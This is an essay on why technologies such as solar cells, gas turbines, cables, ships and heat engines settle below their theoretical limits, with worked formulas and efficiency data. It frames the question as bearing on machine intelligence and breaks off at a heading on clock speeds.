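# Why technologies stop short of their theoretical limits, and what this implies for machine intelligence

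## What a performance limit is and how far technologies fall short of it

Airliners in the 2020s cruise no faster than those of the 1960s, although other aircraft have flown more than three times as fast. Many technologies similarly improve quickly for some decades, then slowly, and level off well below the best that physics allows. Some people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to level off in the same way, perhaps not far above human ability. Others reply that whatever held back airliners does not apply to software. To judge either claim, we first need to define "limit", which people use to mean two different things.

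A *theoretical limit* is the best performance that a law of physics or a mathematical theorem allows for a stated task. A *design limit* is the best performance possible with one kind of design, and engineers regularly exceed it by switching to a different kind. The *gap* is how far performance in ordinary use falls short of the relevant limit, expressed as a ratio or a percentage.

### How solar cells passed a limit

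Sunlight arrives as photons, packets of energy that vary widely in size. The light-absorbing material in a solar cell has an energy threshold, called its band gap. Photons below the threshold pass through. Each photon above it frees one electron, and any energy beyond the threshold turns to heat. A lower threshold therefore lets the material absorb more photons but wastes more of the energy in each. At the best threshold, a cell with a single absorbing layer (a "single-junction" cell) can convert at most 33.7% of the energy in sunlight, according to pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent*. This is called the Shockley–Queisser limit, after the two physicists who worked out the reasoning in 1961.

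Silicon, the material of nearly all solar panels, has a lower maximum efficiency because its threshold is slightly off the best value and some of its freed electrons pass their energy to one another instead of to the circuit. The review *Highlights of mainstream solar cell efficiencies in 2025* cites a paper that puts silicon's limit at 29.4%. (The Chinese manufacturer LONGi (2026) mistakenly gives the 33.7% figure as the limit for silicon cells, but it is the limit for the ideal single-junction material.) LONGi's best silicon cell reached 28.29% in September 2026 (Bellini, 2026, *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*), so further spending can add only about one percentage point.

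Adding a second layer raises the limit. In a "tandem" cell, a film of perovskite, a type of crystal with a higher threshold, sits on top of the silicon. The perovskite absorbs the energetic photons and wastes less of their energy, and the silicon absorbs those that pass through. The limit for this pair is about 43%. PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* lists the company's progress: 33.9% in November 2023, 34.6% in June 2024, then 34.85%, 35.2% and, in July 2026, 35.5%. Even the 2023 cell exceeded the Shockley–Queisser limit of 33.7%, which was possible because that limit applies to cells with one junction and this cell has two.

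An infinite stack of layers, each tuned to its own slice of the spectrum, could in theory convert about 68% of ordinary sunlight, and an ideal engine running on heat at the temperature of the sun's surface could convert about 95%. Solar power therefore has limits at roughly 29, 34, 43, 68 and 95%, all of them correct. Which one applies depends on whether one holds fixed the material, the number of layers, or only the laws of thermodynamics.

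### Four theoretical limits

The 95% comes from a formula that the French engineer Sadi Carnot's work of 1824 made possible. A heat engine takes in heat at a high temperature Th, turns some of it into work and discards the rest at a lower temperature Tc. Its efficiency can never exceed

1 − Tc/Th

with both temperatures in kelvin, that is, degrees above absolute zero. The reason lies in entropy, a measure of disorder whose total never falls. An engine that takes in an amount of heat Qh takes in entropy Qh/Th with it. To get rid of that entropy it has to discard an amount of heat Qc large enough that Qc/Tc is at least Qh/Th. Only the remainder, Qh − Qc, is available as work.

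The newest gas turbines burn fuel at about 1,600 °C (1,873 K) and discard heat to surroundings at perhaps 15 °C (288 K), which gives a Carnot limit of 1 − 288/1,873, or 85%. Even a flawless turbine would fall short of this limit, because its flame heats the compressed air over a range of temperatures, from about 480 °C upward. Averaging over that range gives a design limit of about 77%. The Carnot formula also has no term for time, and an engine reaches the full Carnot efficiency only by running infinitely slowly.

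Wind turbines have a limit of their own, which the German physicist Albert Betz published in 1920. A rotor takes energy from the wind by slowing it down. If it stopped the air completely, the air would pile up behind the blades and no more could pass; if it did not slow the air at all, it would gain nothing. Suppose the air leaves at a fraction x of its original speed. It crosses the rotor at the average of the two speeds, and the share of the wind's energy that the rotor captures is

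½(1 + x)(1 − x²)

This reaches its maximum of 16/27, or 59.3%, when x is one third. The result assumes a bare rotor. A funnel-shaped duct around the blades draws in air from a wider area and can raise the figure above 16/27, if we count only the wind that would have met the rotor itself. This is why the definition includes the words "for a stated task".

The other two limits concern information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of memory must release heat of at least

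kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Erasing means setting the bit to zero whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, the entropy of the memory falls, and the surroundings must take up the difference as heat. At room temperature (300 K) this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so that one watt would suffice to erase some 350 billion billion bits a second. Landauer's limit applies to erasure only. A computation that never discards information could in principle use less.

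Claude Shannon's limit, from 1948, is a theorem about communication. A channel with bandwidth B (in hertz), signal power S and random noise of power N can carry at most

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second with as few errors as one likes. Above that rate, errors are unavoidable whatever code the sender uses. A channel one megahertz wide whose signal is a thousand times as strong as its noise carries about 10 million bits per second. Doubling the power raises this to 11 million, so the sender pays 100% more for 10%. Communication is also a field where engineers came very close to the theoretical limit: codes in common use since the 1990s need only about a decibel (26%) more power than Shannon's formula demands. Radio spectrum and transmitter power are expensive, computation for decoding became cheap, and the last few steps were worth taking.

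Landauer's and Shannon's limits apply to both brains and computers. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and Shannon's is the maximum rate at which bits can be sent reliably over a channel. Neither sets a maximum on how well a system can reason, and no one has a formula for that comparable to Carnot's for heat engines.

### Measured gaps

Gas-burning power stations got past one design limit in much the same way as solar cells did. In a combined-cycle station, the hot exhaust of a gas turbine boils water for a steam turbine, so the second turbine uses heat that the first would waste. The record efficiency has risen steadily. *Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant* (2011) gives 60.75% for a Siemens turbine at Irsching in Bavaria, against 58.5% for the previous generation. GE (2018) announced 63.08% at Nagoya in Japan. The current record in Guinness World Records'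 *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* is 64.18%, set at Keadby 2 in England in May 2024. Modern Power Systems adds that this figure comes from on-site tests, which the testers corrected to standard conditions and outside companies evaluated. The figure describes the station's performance under favourable conditions.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects heat rates for everyday stations, which measure the fuel energy used per kilowatt-hour of electricity. EIA's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source* gives an average of 7,548 British thermal units (Btu) for American combined-cycle stations in 2024. A kilowatt-hour is 3,412 Btu, so the efficiency is 45%. Comparing that with 64% would exaggerate the gap, because the EIA counts the heat that escapes with water vapor in the exhaust as part of the fuel's energy and manufacturers don't. The American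 average is about 50% by the manufacturers' convention.

Some of the remaining gap is due to age, because owners do not scrap a working power station when a better one comes out. The American Public Power Association, citing EIA data, reports that stations built from 2010 to 2022 averaged 6,960 Btu per kilowatt-hour (about 54% on the manufacturers' convention), while about half of the country's combined-cycle capacity dates from 2000 to 2006.

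Size accounts for much of the difference in efficiency between record solar cells and commercial products. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) lists LONGi's stacked devices from the same edition of the standard record tables: 35.2% for a cell of one square centimeter, 34.3% for a cell of 261 square centimeters, 31.4% for a small module (a finished panel) and 29.4% for a module of 1.7 square meters. Larger areas are more likely to contain flaws, and modules have edges and gaps that generate no power. Among products on sale, LONGi's new silicon module of June 2026 has an efficiency of 25.2%. Mainstream silicon cells average 22–24%, according to the manufacturer Oxford PV in PV Tech's *Oxford PV posts 28.6% efficiency on commercial perovskite-silicon tandem cell*. Oxford PV makes the rival stacked cells and has no incentive to overstate silicon's efficiency, but the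 range is plausible for panels already on roofs.

The wind figures in the table are round engineering values for a large turbine at its best wind speed.

| Technology | Limit | Best result | Typical product | Share of the limit: best, typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon solar cell | 29.4% (design limit) | 28.29% (September 2026) | 22–24% | 96%, 78% |
| Stacked silicon-perovskite cell | 43% (design limit) | 35.5% (July 2026) | none established | 83%, – |
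| Wind turbine | 59.3% (Betz) | about 50% | about 45% | 84%, 76% |
| Combined-cycle gas station | 85% (Carnot) | 64.18% (May 2024) | about 50% (US average, 2024) | 76%, 59% |

The silicon row uses a narrow design limit and the gas row a broad theoretical one, so the two rows don't show that solar engineers have done better than turbine engineers. Thermodynamics allows an efficiency of 95% for sunlight, and an ordinary silicon cell reaches about a quarter of that. The best gas station reaches 84% of the 77% efficiency that a flawless turbine could achieve.

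### Three reasons for stopping

When a gap persists for decades even though engineers know how to narrow it, it is usually because the next gain costs too much, makes something else worse, or is something nobody wants.

The first is a matter of *marginal cost*, which is what the next small improvement costs, and *marginal value*, which is what that improvement is worth to the buyer. For example, a gas-fired power station of 850 megawatts, about the size of Keadby 2, might run for 5,000 hours a year and buy gas at $30 per megawatt-hour. (The prices in this example are invented.) Raising its efficiency from 63% to 64% would save about 105,000 megawatt-hours of gas, or $3.2 million, every year. If the more efficient turbine costs an extra $25 million, it pays for itself in eight years, and the owner should probably buy it. If the same station runs for only 1,000 hours a year, as a reserve for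 windless days, the saving falls to $0.6 million a year and the turbine takes forty years to pay for itself. The owner should then buy the less efficient turbine, for economic rather than physical reasons.

As a technology matures, the marginal value of improving it tends to fall and the marginal cost tends to rise. Raising efficiency from 30% to 31% would have saved the same station more than four times as much gas as raising it from 63% to 64%. Later improvements also tend to cost more, because engineers have usually made the cheap ones first. GE claimed in 2016 that raising the efficiency of power plants by 1% normally takes ten years of development. The record has risen faster than that, by 3.4 percentage points between 2011 and 2024, though the makers' announcements mix gross and net figures. The *economic optimum* is the point where marginal cost has risen to equal marginal value, and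 a sensible buyer stops there even if the theoretical limit is still far off.

The second reason, damage to something else, involves a *trade-off frontier*, the set of designs in which one quality can improve only if another gets worse. An ordinary solar cell has thin metal lines on its front to collect the current. Wider lines have less electrical resistance but shade more of the silicon. A careless design can be improved on both counts, but once a design reaches the frontier, its maker has to choose between lower resistance and less shading. A different kind of design can move the frontier. LONGi's record silicon cells have all their contacts on the back, where they don't shade the silicon, but this makes the cells more complicated to manufacture. A solar module's measured efficiency can also trade off against the strength of its frame. According to pv magazine, testers mask the module's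 edges during measurement so that manufacturers don't have to weaken the frame to set a record.

Some technologies stop short of their limits because few buyers want further gains. The compact disc, introduced in 1982, reproduces sound up to about 20,000 hertz, the top of the range of human hearing. Engineers can record much higher frequencies, but few listeners have paid for them.

The conditions under which progress resumes depend on which of these explanations applies. A cheaper process can make a gain affordable, and a new design can remove a trade-off. But if there are no buyers, better engineering alone will not help, and someone has to find a new use.

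### What a plateau does not show

A *plateau* is a long period in which one measure of performance hardly improves, though others may. For example, the EIA's average for American coal-fired steam plants went from 10,080 Btu per kilowatt-hour in 2014 to 10,018 in 2024, an improvement of 0.6%. EconoTimes' *US energy agency finds gas power plants have become more efficient* reported in November 2026 that coal plants had become slightly less efficient in actual operation since 2001.

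Even when one measure of a technology barely changes, another can change quickly. Between 2010 and 2020 the efficiency of a typical solar panel rose by only about five percentage points, while its price per watt fell by roughly 90%. Solar power spread across the world because of this fall in price, which efficiency figures alone would not show. Gas turbines became quicker to start as well as more efficient. The Irsching station could supply more than 500 megawatts within half an hour, which is important on a grid with many wind farms.

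It also matters which machines one measures. The record efficiency of combined-cycle power stations kept rising from 2014 to 2024. The average heat rate of American stations improved by only 1.4% over the same years, which looks like a plateau, because the average mostly reflects machines bought long before.

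## How rising costs put the best buy below the best possible

In 1881 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out how thick an electric cable ought to be. Towns were beginning to install electric light, and copper was expensive. A copper wire loses some of the power it carries as heat, and a thicker wire loses less. The theoretical limit is a wire that loses nothing, and buyers can get as close to it as they like by paying for more copper.

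Let A be the area of the wire's cross-section. The price of the copper is proportional to A, so the interest on that money comes to some amount aA each year. The lost power is inversely proportional to A and costs b/A each year. The total is

aA + b/A

A little more copper saves a lot of power when the wire is thin and hardly any when it is thick. One more unit of area costs a and saves b/A². These are equal when

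A = √(b/a)

At the lowest total cost, the copper and the lost power each cost √(ab) a year. Engineers call this equality Kelvin's rule. Doubling the copper from there would halve the lost power but raise the total cost by 25%. A wire with only 20% too much copper costs less than 2% more than the best one.

In a paper reprinted in *Mathematical and Physical Papers*, Thomson calculated the most economical wire thickness from the prices of the day: £70 for a ton of copper, 5% interest, and £10 for one horsepower running day and night for a year. For an arc lamp that draws 21 amperes twelve hours a day, the best wire is about 7 millimeters across. He pointed out that, contrary to a common belief, the length of the line doesn't affect the best thickness, because a line twice as long needs twice the copper and wastes twice the power.

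Thomson had also suggested sending power 300 miles from Niagara Falls through a copper wire half an inch thick. The wire would take in 26,250 horsepower and lose a fifth of it. By his formula, this wire was the best buy only if power at the falls cost about one twenty-eighth of the English price. He doubted that it could be so cheap and concluded that a thicker wire would probably be better. At the full English price, the best wire would have had about 5.3 times the cross-section (the square root of 28) and would have lost only about 4% of the power.

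When Joseph Larmor edited Thomson's papers in 1911, he noted that high-voltage alternating current had changed the practical problem entirely. At ten times the voltage, a line carries the same power with a tenth of the current. Heat is proportional to the square of the current, so b falls to a hundredth. If we ignore the cost of insulation and transformers, the best wire then needs a tenth of the copper and wastes a tenth of the power. Kelvin's rule still held, but the new design had moved the optimum much closer to the limit.

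### The cheapest speed for a ship

A ship's owner faces a similar choice about speed. The resistance of the water grows roughly with the square of the speed, and the power needed is resistance times speed, so the fuel burned per day grows roughly with the cube. Say a ship burns kv³ tonnes a day at a speed of v knots, and fuel costs p per tonne. The ship also costs a fixed amount C per day for hire, crew and insurance, however fast it goes. It covers 24v nautical miles a day, so each mile costs

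(C + pkv³) / 24v

Going faster spreads the fixed cost over more miles but raises the fuel burned on each one. Apart from the factor of 24, the cost per mile is C/v + pkv². It stops falling and starts to rise where C/v² equals 2pkv, which gives

v = (C/2kp)^(1/3)

At this speed the daily fuel bill is exactly half the fixed cost.

In an invented but realistic example, a ship has fixed costs of $40,000 a day and burns $60,000 of fuel a day at 20 knots. Then kp is 60,000/20³, or 7.5, and the cheapest speed is the cube root of 40,000/15, or about 13.9 knots.

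| Speed (knots) | Fuel per day | Total per day | Cost per nautical mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $7,500 | $47,500 | $198 |
| 13.9 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $180 |
| 16 | $30,700 | $70,700 | $184 |
| 20 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $208 |
| 24 | $103,700 | $143,700 | $249 |

The engine can drive the ship at 20 knots, but the owner saves money by running it at a third of the power that speed requires. Because of the cube root, the cheapest speed changes proportionally less than prices do. It falls to 11 knots if the price of fuel doubles, and rises to 17.5 if the fixed cost doubles instead. It would reach 20 knots only if fuel cost a third as much or the fixed cost tripled.

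The cargo also affects the cheapest speed, because its owner has money tied up in it until it arrives. *Ship speed optimization* (Psaraftis and Kontovas, 2014) includes this in the daily cost by multiplying the cargo's value by the owner's yearly cost of capital and dividing by 365. It values furniture shipped through Los Angeles and Long Beach at about $14,000 a tonne, and optical and medical instruments at $95,000. If the ship above carries 10,000 tonnes of furniture and capital costs 5% a year, the furniture adds about $19,000 a day and raises the cheapest speed to 15.8 knots. The same weight of instruments would add $130,000 a day and raise it to 22.5 knots. This is why expensive goods tend to travel on faster ships than coal or grain.

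The cube law is an approximation. Psaraftis and Kontovas consider it reasonable for tankers, bulk carriers and small ships, but doubtful at very low speeds and for large, fast container ships. It does fit published figures for one large container ship near full speed. *Fuel Consumption by Containership Size and Speed*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, gives about 225 tons of fuel a day at 24 knots and 150 at 21 for a ship carrying around 8,000 containers, which implies an exponent of 3.0. Slowing down saves less further from the speed a ship was built for. *Why Slow Steaming is not a Zero Sum Game* (Debatin, 2021) cites research by Adland, Cariou and Wolff that suggests an exponent of 1.87 there. With 1.87 in place of 3, the cheapest speed in the example is 17.3 knots instead of 13.9. The true figure for such a ship is probably between the two, and both are well below 20.

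### Slow steaming

Container lines began to slow their ships in 2007, a practice called slow steaming. According to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Slow steaming in container shipping*, the price of ship fuel in Rotterdam rose from $220 a ton in January 2007 to more than $700 in July 2008, and the lines cut their speed from 22–23 knots to 18 or less. If only the fuel price had changed, a ship's speed under the formula would have fallen from 22.5 knots to 15.3.

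The Danish company Maersk first had to find out how low a load its engines could safely run at. Psaraftis and Kontovas report that in trials on 110 ships, Maersk found 10% of full load was safe, where the usual minimum had been 40–60%. At 10% load, a ship travels at about half its design speed.

A weekly service needs as many ships as its round trip takes weeks, so sailing more slowly takes more ships. Lojiport's *Pros and cons to slowing box ships further* quotes the consultancy Drewry as saying that services between Asia and northern Europe used eight ships on average when they sailed at close to 24 knots. They later used 10 to 13, and the two services that Drewry examined sailed at around 16 knots. The lines were paying for extra ships to save fuel, much as a cable buyer pays for extra copper to save power.

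Shipbuilders then designed for the lower speeds. Maersk's Triple-E ships, which carry 18,000 standard containers, have a design speed of 17.8 knots, compared with 22–25 knots for earlier ships. A few container ships could reach 33 knots around 1970, and Psaraftis and Kontovas say fuel prices are the main reason none do now. Merchant ships became slower even as marine engineering improved.

Ships can also speed up. The shipping association BIMCO found that container lines sailed up to 4% faster during the COVID-19 pandemic, when demand was strong and ports were congested. By the first quarter of 2023 the average speed was down to 13.8 knots, and BIMCO's *Liner supply falls as operators reduce average sailing speed by 4%* (2023) suggested that it could fall by 10% before 2025. Instead it rose, averaging 14.4 knots in 2023, 14.8 in 2024 and 14.7 in 2025 to date, according to Maritime Professional's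 *Container Vessels*. Attacks on ships in the Red Sea had sent much of the traffic between Asia and Europe around Africa, and a longer route ties up more ships, which makes each ship's time more valuable. Ships from Asia to northern Europe were 21.7% faster in the first three quarters of 2025 than in the same months of 2018, according to the Journal of Commerce (2026).

In 2026 the conflict with Iran made fuel expensive again. Port News' *Fuel prices up, ships slow down* reports that low-sulphur fuel oil in Singapore reached a record $1,201 a tonne on March 13. ENGINE's *Costly bunker fuel puts brakes on boxship speeds* (2026) cites the research firm Alphaliner, whose averages are higher than BIMCO's, as calculating that the world's container ships slowed from an average of 15.58 knots in late 2025 to 15.22 in mid-April.

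### A general rule for the gap

The ship's optimum does not depend on a nearby physical limit, but the cable's does, and many technologies are more like the cable. Suppose performance x can approach a limit L, and each unit of performance is worth v to the buyer. (From here on v is a value, not a speed.) Suppose also that the cost is c/(L − x), so that it doubles every time the remaining gap halves. The buyer wants to make

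vx − c/(L − x)

as large as possible. Write g for the gap, L − x. Narrowing it by one small unit is worth v and costs c/g². The two are equal when

g = √(c/v)

The value of performance has to quadruple to halve the gap between the best buy and the theoretical limit, and it has to rise a hundredfold to cut that gap to a tenth.

For example, suppose the limit is 100 points, each point is worth $1 million, and a design costs $100 million divided by its distance from the limit in points. The best buy is then 10 points short of the limit. Narrowing the gap to 5 points would cost another $10 million and add only $5 million in value. For a 5-point gap to be the best buy, each point would have to be worth $4 million, and for a 1-point gap, $100 million.

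Kelvin's rule is a case of this formula. The gap is the share of power lost, and the copper needed is inversely proportional to it, so power 28 times as expensive reduced the most economical loss at Niagara by a factor of only 5.3.

The square root depends on the assumed shape of the cost curve. If cost grows with the inverse square of the gap, value must rise eightfold to halve the gap. If each halving of the gap costs the same amount, doubling the value is enough. If the last step to the limit costs less than it is worth, a sensible buyer takes it and no gap remains. Improvements usually get more expensive, including for language models unless their developers find better methods, but estimating the gap also requires knowing how quickly the cost rises.

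The best gap also changes over time. Better methods reduce c, and cutting c to a quarter halves the best gap, as would quadrupling the value. Having more users also shrinks the best gap when the main cost is working out a design, because the maker pays for the design once and can copy it for everyone. With N users, the gain is worth N times as much, so the best gap is √(c/(Nv)), and quadrupling the number of users halves it.

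### Technologies that nearly reach their limits

Error-correcting codes have come about as close to a theoretical limit as anything engineers make. The sender adds extra bits calculated from the message, and the receiver uses them to correct errors from noise. Without a code, limiting errors to one bit in 100,000 takes more than nine times the minimum power set by Shannon's limit. The standard code that NASA adopted for its spacecraft in the 1970s reduced this to about 1.8 times the minimum.

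Chung, Forney and colleagues (2001), in *On the design of low-density parity-check codes*, then designed a code that would come within 0.0045 decibels of the limit, or about 0.1% more power than the minimum, if blocks of data were infinitely long. In a simulation with a somewhat simpler code and blocks of ten million bits, they came within 0.04 decibels, or 0.9%, at an error rate of one bit in a million.

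Low-density parity-check codes approach the theoretical limit without a steep rise in the work of decoding. A receiver that compared the incoming signal with every possible message would have to do twice as much work for each bit added to the message. These codes instead use many small checks, in each of which a handful of bits must add up to an even number. The decoder starts with a rough probability for every bit, adjusts each one according to the checks it belongs to, and repeats this until all the checks are satisfied. The work in each round grows only in proportion to the length of the block. *Iterative Decoding of Low-Density Parity Check Codes* (Guruswami, 2006) describes such algorithms as extremely efficient both in theory and in practice. Robert Gallager invented these codes around 1960, when computers were too weak to make much use of them, and engineers largely ignored them until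 the mid-1990s.

Getting so close to the limit adds delay, because the receiver needs the whole block before it can finish decoding. At a million bits per second, a block of ten million bits takes ten seconds to arrive. That would ruin a telephone call but hardly matters to a probe at Saturn, whose signals take more than an hour to reach Earth. Even with the best possible code, halving the shortfall in transmission rate requires blocks four times as long, and so four times the delay. Products therefore use much shorter blocks than the record code. Satellite television has used blocks of 64,800 bits since the 2000s, and the 2009 Wi-Fi standard has a maximum of 1,944. These codes give up part of a decibel or more in exchange for quick responses and small, cheap chips, so here too the best buy falls short of the best possible, though only slightly.

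Large power transformers, which raise or lower the voltage on the grid, typically deliver more than 99.5% of the power they take in, partly because of their size. If every dimension of a transformer doubles while the current and magnetic flux per unit area stay the same, it contains eight times as much metal and wastes eight times as much power. But it can handle sixteen times as much power, so the fraction wasted falls by half.

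The other reason is that a small percentage of a large flow is worth a lot of money. A transformer that carries 500 megawatts all year and loses 0.3% of it wastes about $660,000 a year at $50 per megawatt-hour. Cutting that loss by a tenth, which raises the efficiency from 99.70% to 99.73%, saves $66,000 a year for several decades, so a utility will pay for better steel and thicker copper. A phone charger that wastes two watts for two hours a day costs its owner about 25 cents a year. Nobody will pay much to improve it, even though it wastes a far larger share of its power. Utilities often apply Kelvin's rule directly by putting a price on each kilowatt of loss when they ask manufacturers for bids. The higher efficiency requires more material, and the largest transformers weigh several hundred tonnes and are difficult to move.

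### Testing the explanation

Whenever a technology levels off, one can say that further gains were worth less than they cost. This explains nothing if the only evidence for it is that the technology leveled off. Suppose the owner in the example above keeps sailing at 20 knots, although the formula gives 13.9. A defender of the formula could infer from the speed alone that a day of the ship's time must be worth $120,000.

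Research on ship speeds has this problem. Much of it follows a model that David Ronen published in 1982. Ge, Beullens and Hudson point out in *Chain Effect and Future Profit Potential* that Ronen's version for empty ships depends on a daily value of the ship's time, and that he did not explain how to determine it. Researchers who choose that value after seeing a ship's speed can make any speed look optimal.

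Thomson's calculation does not have this weakness. He started from the prices of copper and power and calculated a thickness that anyone could compare with real wires. Similar tests are possible in shipping, where fuel prices and hire rates are public, but their results are mixed.

One test of the prediction is how costs split between fuel and hire. Under the cube law, fuel at the cheapest speed is a third of the total daily cost, whatever the prices are. FreightWaves quotes the analyst Petter Haugen as saying that a very large oil tanker's costs were about 80% hire and 20% fuel for much of the 1990s, and that the shares later reversed. If those shares describe ships at their actual speeds, the tankers should have gone about a quarter faster in the 1990s, which their engines may not have allowed, and half as fast later. The cargo, which these figures leave out, may explain part of the mismatch.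 Two million barrels of oil at $100 each tie up $200 million, which at 5% a year costs about $27,000 a day. That may be as much as the ship's hire in a bad market. Fuel use also falls less steeply than the cube law implies when a tanker slows down a lot. Both corrections are fair because they can be measured separately, but they make the prediction much less precise.

Another test is how strongly speeds respond to prices. *Missing in Action?* used tracking data on the speeds of very large tankers leaving the Persian Gulf for Japan, South Korea and China from 2006 to 2012, and found some support for the theory. The speeds of tankers sailing empty between 2013 and 2015 changed with freight rates and fuel prices in the expected direction, but by less than the theory predicts. Container ships also slowed only slightly in 2026, by 2.3%. The formula predicts a drop of that size when fuel prices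 rise by 7%, and the actual rise was far larger.

The formula is harder to fit to the years after 2008. Fuel in Rotterdam fell below $200 a ton in December 2008, less than it had cost before slow steaming began, yet the ships did not return to their old speeds. Part of the explanation is that trade had collapsed and the lines had more ships than they could fill, so a day of a ship's time was worth little, which charter rates can confirm. That is consistent with the formula. But there were other influences besides fuel and hire. The Maersk executive Lars Mikael Jensen told Seatrade Maritime that the company had designed its network around slow steaming and would change it only if fuel stayed cheap for a long time. Customers also wanted lower emissions. A company that has rebuilt its schedules and fleet around one optimal speed has to pay to move to another, so its speed depends partly on past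 prices.

CE Delft's *Impact of fuel prices on energy efficiency of maritime ships* (2024) found statistical evidence, which CE Delft believed to be the first, that fuel prices affect how efficient new ships are. The relationship was weaker after 2015, and CE Delft suggests that efficiency rules such as the international design standard for new ships are a likely reason. When a rule demands more efficiency than buyers would choose, the efficiency of new ships reflects the rule rather than what efficiency is worth to their owners.

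## Why running fast wastes energy: engines and computer chips

Like ships, heat engines and computer chips waste more energy the faster they work. Both could get much closer to their theoretical limits by running very slowly, but they would then produce very little.

### An engine at the Carnot limit delivers no power

To reach the Carnot limit of 1 − Tc/Th, the steam or gas inside an engine has to take in heat at exactly the temperature of the heat source (Th) and give it up at exactly the temperature of the surroundings (Tc). But heat flows only from hotter things to colder ones, so no heat enters steam that is already as hot as the source. With a tiny temperature difference, heat does flow, and the engine comes close to the Carnot limit, but it does work very slowly.

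An engine also produces no power when the temperature differences are as large as possible. Ouerdane, Apertet and colleagues (2014) describe this opposite extreme in *Continuity and boundary conditions in thermodynamics*. The steam stays at one temperature, halfway between the source and the surroundings, and heat flows in and straight out again. The engine does no work because it would have to take in heat at a higher temperature than it releases it. It delivers its maximum power somewhere between the two extremes.

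Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn, physicists at the University of British Columbia, worked out the efficiency at that point in *Efficiency of a Carnot engine at maximum power output* (1975). Ahlborn and Curzon (2025), in *Maximum Power Efficiency*, recall that two journals rejected the result, and that the referee for a third found no mistake but doubted its relevance. Johal and Jayannavar (2019), in *The many avatars of Curzon-Ahlborn efficiency*, trace the same result back to 1929, and several engineers had derived it again in the 1950s while working on nuclear power.

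The derivation assumes that the engine itself is perfect and that the only losses occur as heat passes through the walls on its way in and out. Say the steam takes in heat at temperature T1, somewhat below Th, and gives it up at T2, somewhat above Tc. A perfect engine working between T1 and T2 has efficiency η = 1 − T2/T1. If heat flows in proportion to the temperature difference, the engine takes in heat at a rate q and gives up the rest, (1 − η)q, where

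q = h₁(Th − T1) and (1 − η)q = h₂(T2 − Tc)

Here h₁ and h₂ measure how easily heat passes through each wall. Replacing T2 with (1 − η)T1 and eliminating T1 gives

q = K(Th − Tc/(1 − η)), with K = h₁h₂/(h₁ + h₂)

The power is ηq. It is zero when η is zero, and zero again when η reaches the Carnot limit. In between, it peaks where (1 − η)² equals Tc/Th, so the efficiency at maximum power is

η = 1 − √(Tc/Th)

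K has dropped out of the result. Better walls increase the power that the engine can deliver, but not its efficiency at maximum power.

Curzon and Ahlborn tested the formula on power stations including West Thurrock, a coal-fired plant on the Thames. *Efficiency at maximum power of low dissipation Carnot engines* (Esposito, Kawai and colleagues, 2010) lists the plant's temperatures as 838 K and 298 K. At those temperatures, the Carnot limit is 64% and the formula gives 40%. The plant's observed efficiency was 36%.

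The same equations show what an ideal engine of this kind would gain or lose by running at a different efficiency between those temperatures:

| Efficiency | Power, compared with the maximum | Heat used, compared with use at maximum power |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 138% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 89% | 72% |
| 60% | 41% | 27% |
| 64% (Carnot limit) | 0 | 0 |

Raising efficiency from 40% to 50% reduces power by 11% and fuel use by 28%, a trade many owners would accept. Going from 50% to 60% cuts the remaining power by more than half. There is no reason to run the engine at 20%, since it would burn more fuel and deliver less power than at 40%.

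### How well the formula describes real power stations

The best point on this curve depends on the relative costs of fuel and construction. The Soviet engineer Ivan Novikov, one of the people who found the formula in the 1950s, pointed out that nuclear power stations cost much more to build than to fuel. He concluded that they are most economic at maximum power, because this minimizes the construction cost per kilowatt. Where fuel is a larger share of the cost, it is more economic to give up some power for efficiency.

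Chen, Yan and colleagues (2001) note in *On the Curzon–Ahlborn efficiency* that real power stations have economic aims and usually don't run at maximum power. They were replying to the engineer Elias Gyftopoulos, who had called the Curzon–Ahlborn formula's agreement with the efficiencies of old power stations "a numerical accident". He argued that nobody had designed those stations for maximum power, and noted that General Electric had just announced a station with an efficiency of 60%. Chen and colleagues answered that the formula was never an upper limit, and that a well-designed engine should run at an efficiency between the formula's value and the Carnot limit. They are right about that, but if the old stations were not running at maximum power, their agreement with the formula still needs another explanation.

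*Efficiency of Energy Conversion Cycles in Finite Time Thermodynamics* (Dumaz, 2026) considers a French pressurized-water reactor, where the water that carries heat from the core averages about 304 °C and the cooling water is about 20 °C. The Carnot limit for these temperatures is 49%, and the formula for efficiency at maximum power gives 29%. The actual efficiency is about 35%. At maximum power, the steam would be about 90 degrees cooler than the water heating it. In real reactors the difference is about 30 degrees, so they run well toward the slow, efficient end of the curve. If the formula uses the temperature of the nuclear fuel, which is much hotter than the water, it gives too high an efficiency. Dumaz concludes that when the formula matches real plants well, it is because two errors cancel. The chosen source temperature is too low, and the formula treats the engine as perfect.

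The formula also depends on how heat is assumed to flow. Esposito and colleagues avoided choosing a particular law of heat flow. They assumed only that an engine approaches perfection as it slows down, with the entropy it produces in each cycle falling in inverse proportion to the time taken. The efficiency at maximum power then lies between

ηC/2 and ηC/(2 − ηC)

where ηC is the Carnot limit. The exact value depends on how the losses divide between the hot and cold sides, and equal losses give Curzon and Ahlborn's formula. For West Thurrock the range is 32% to 48%. Of the 13 power stations that Esposito and colleagues list, seven fall within their ranges, three are above and three below. This is weak support for the theory, because the ranges are wide and the stations may not have been running at maximum power.

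Izumida (2026), in *Beyond low-dissipation regime*, worked out more generally when the formula holds. If heat flow is proportional to the temperature difference, the formula holds however unequal the two walls are. If heat flow instead depends on the difference in 1/T, another common law, the formula holds only approximately, and only when the walls conduct equally well. In that case, West Thurrock's figure would be 38% instead of 40%. For small temperature differences, a wide range of models give an engine without heat leaks about half the Carnot efficiency at maximum power, so this result is more reliable than the exact square root.

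### Why clock speeds stopped rising

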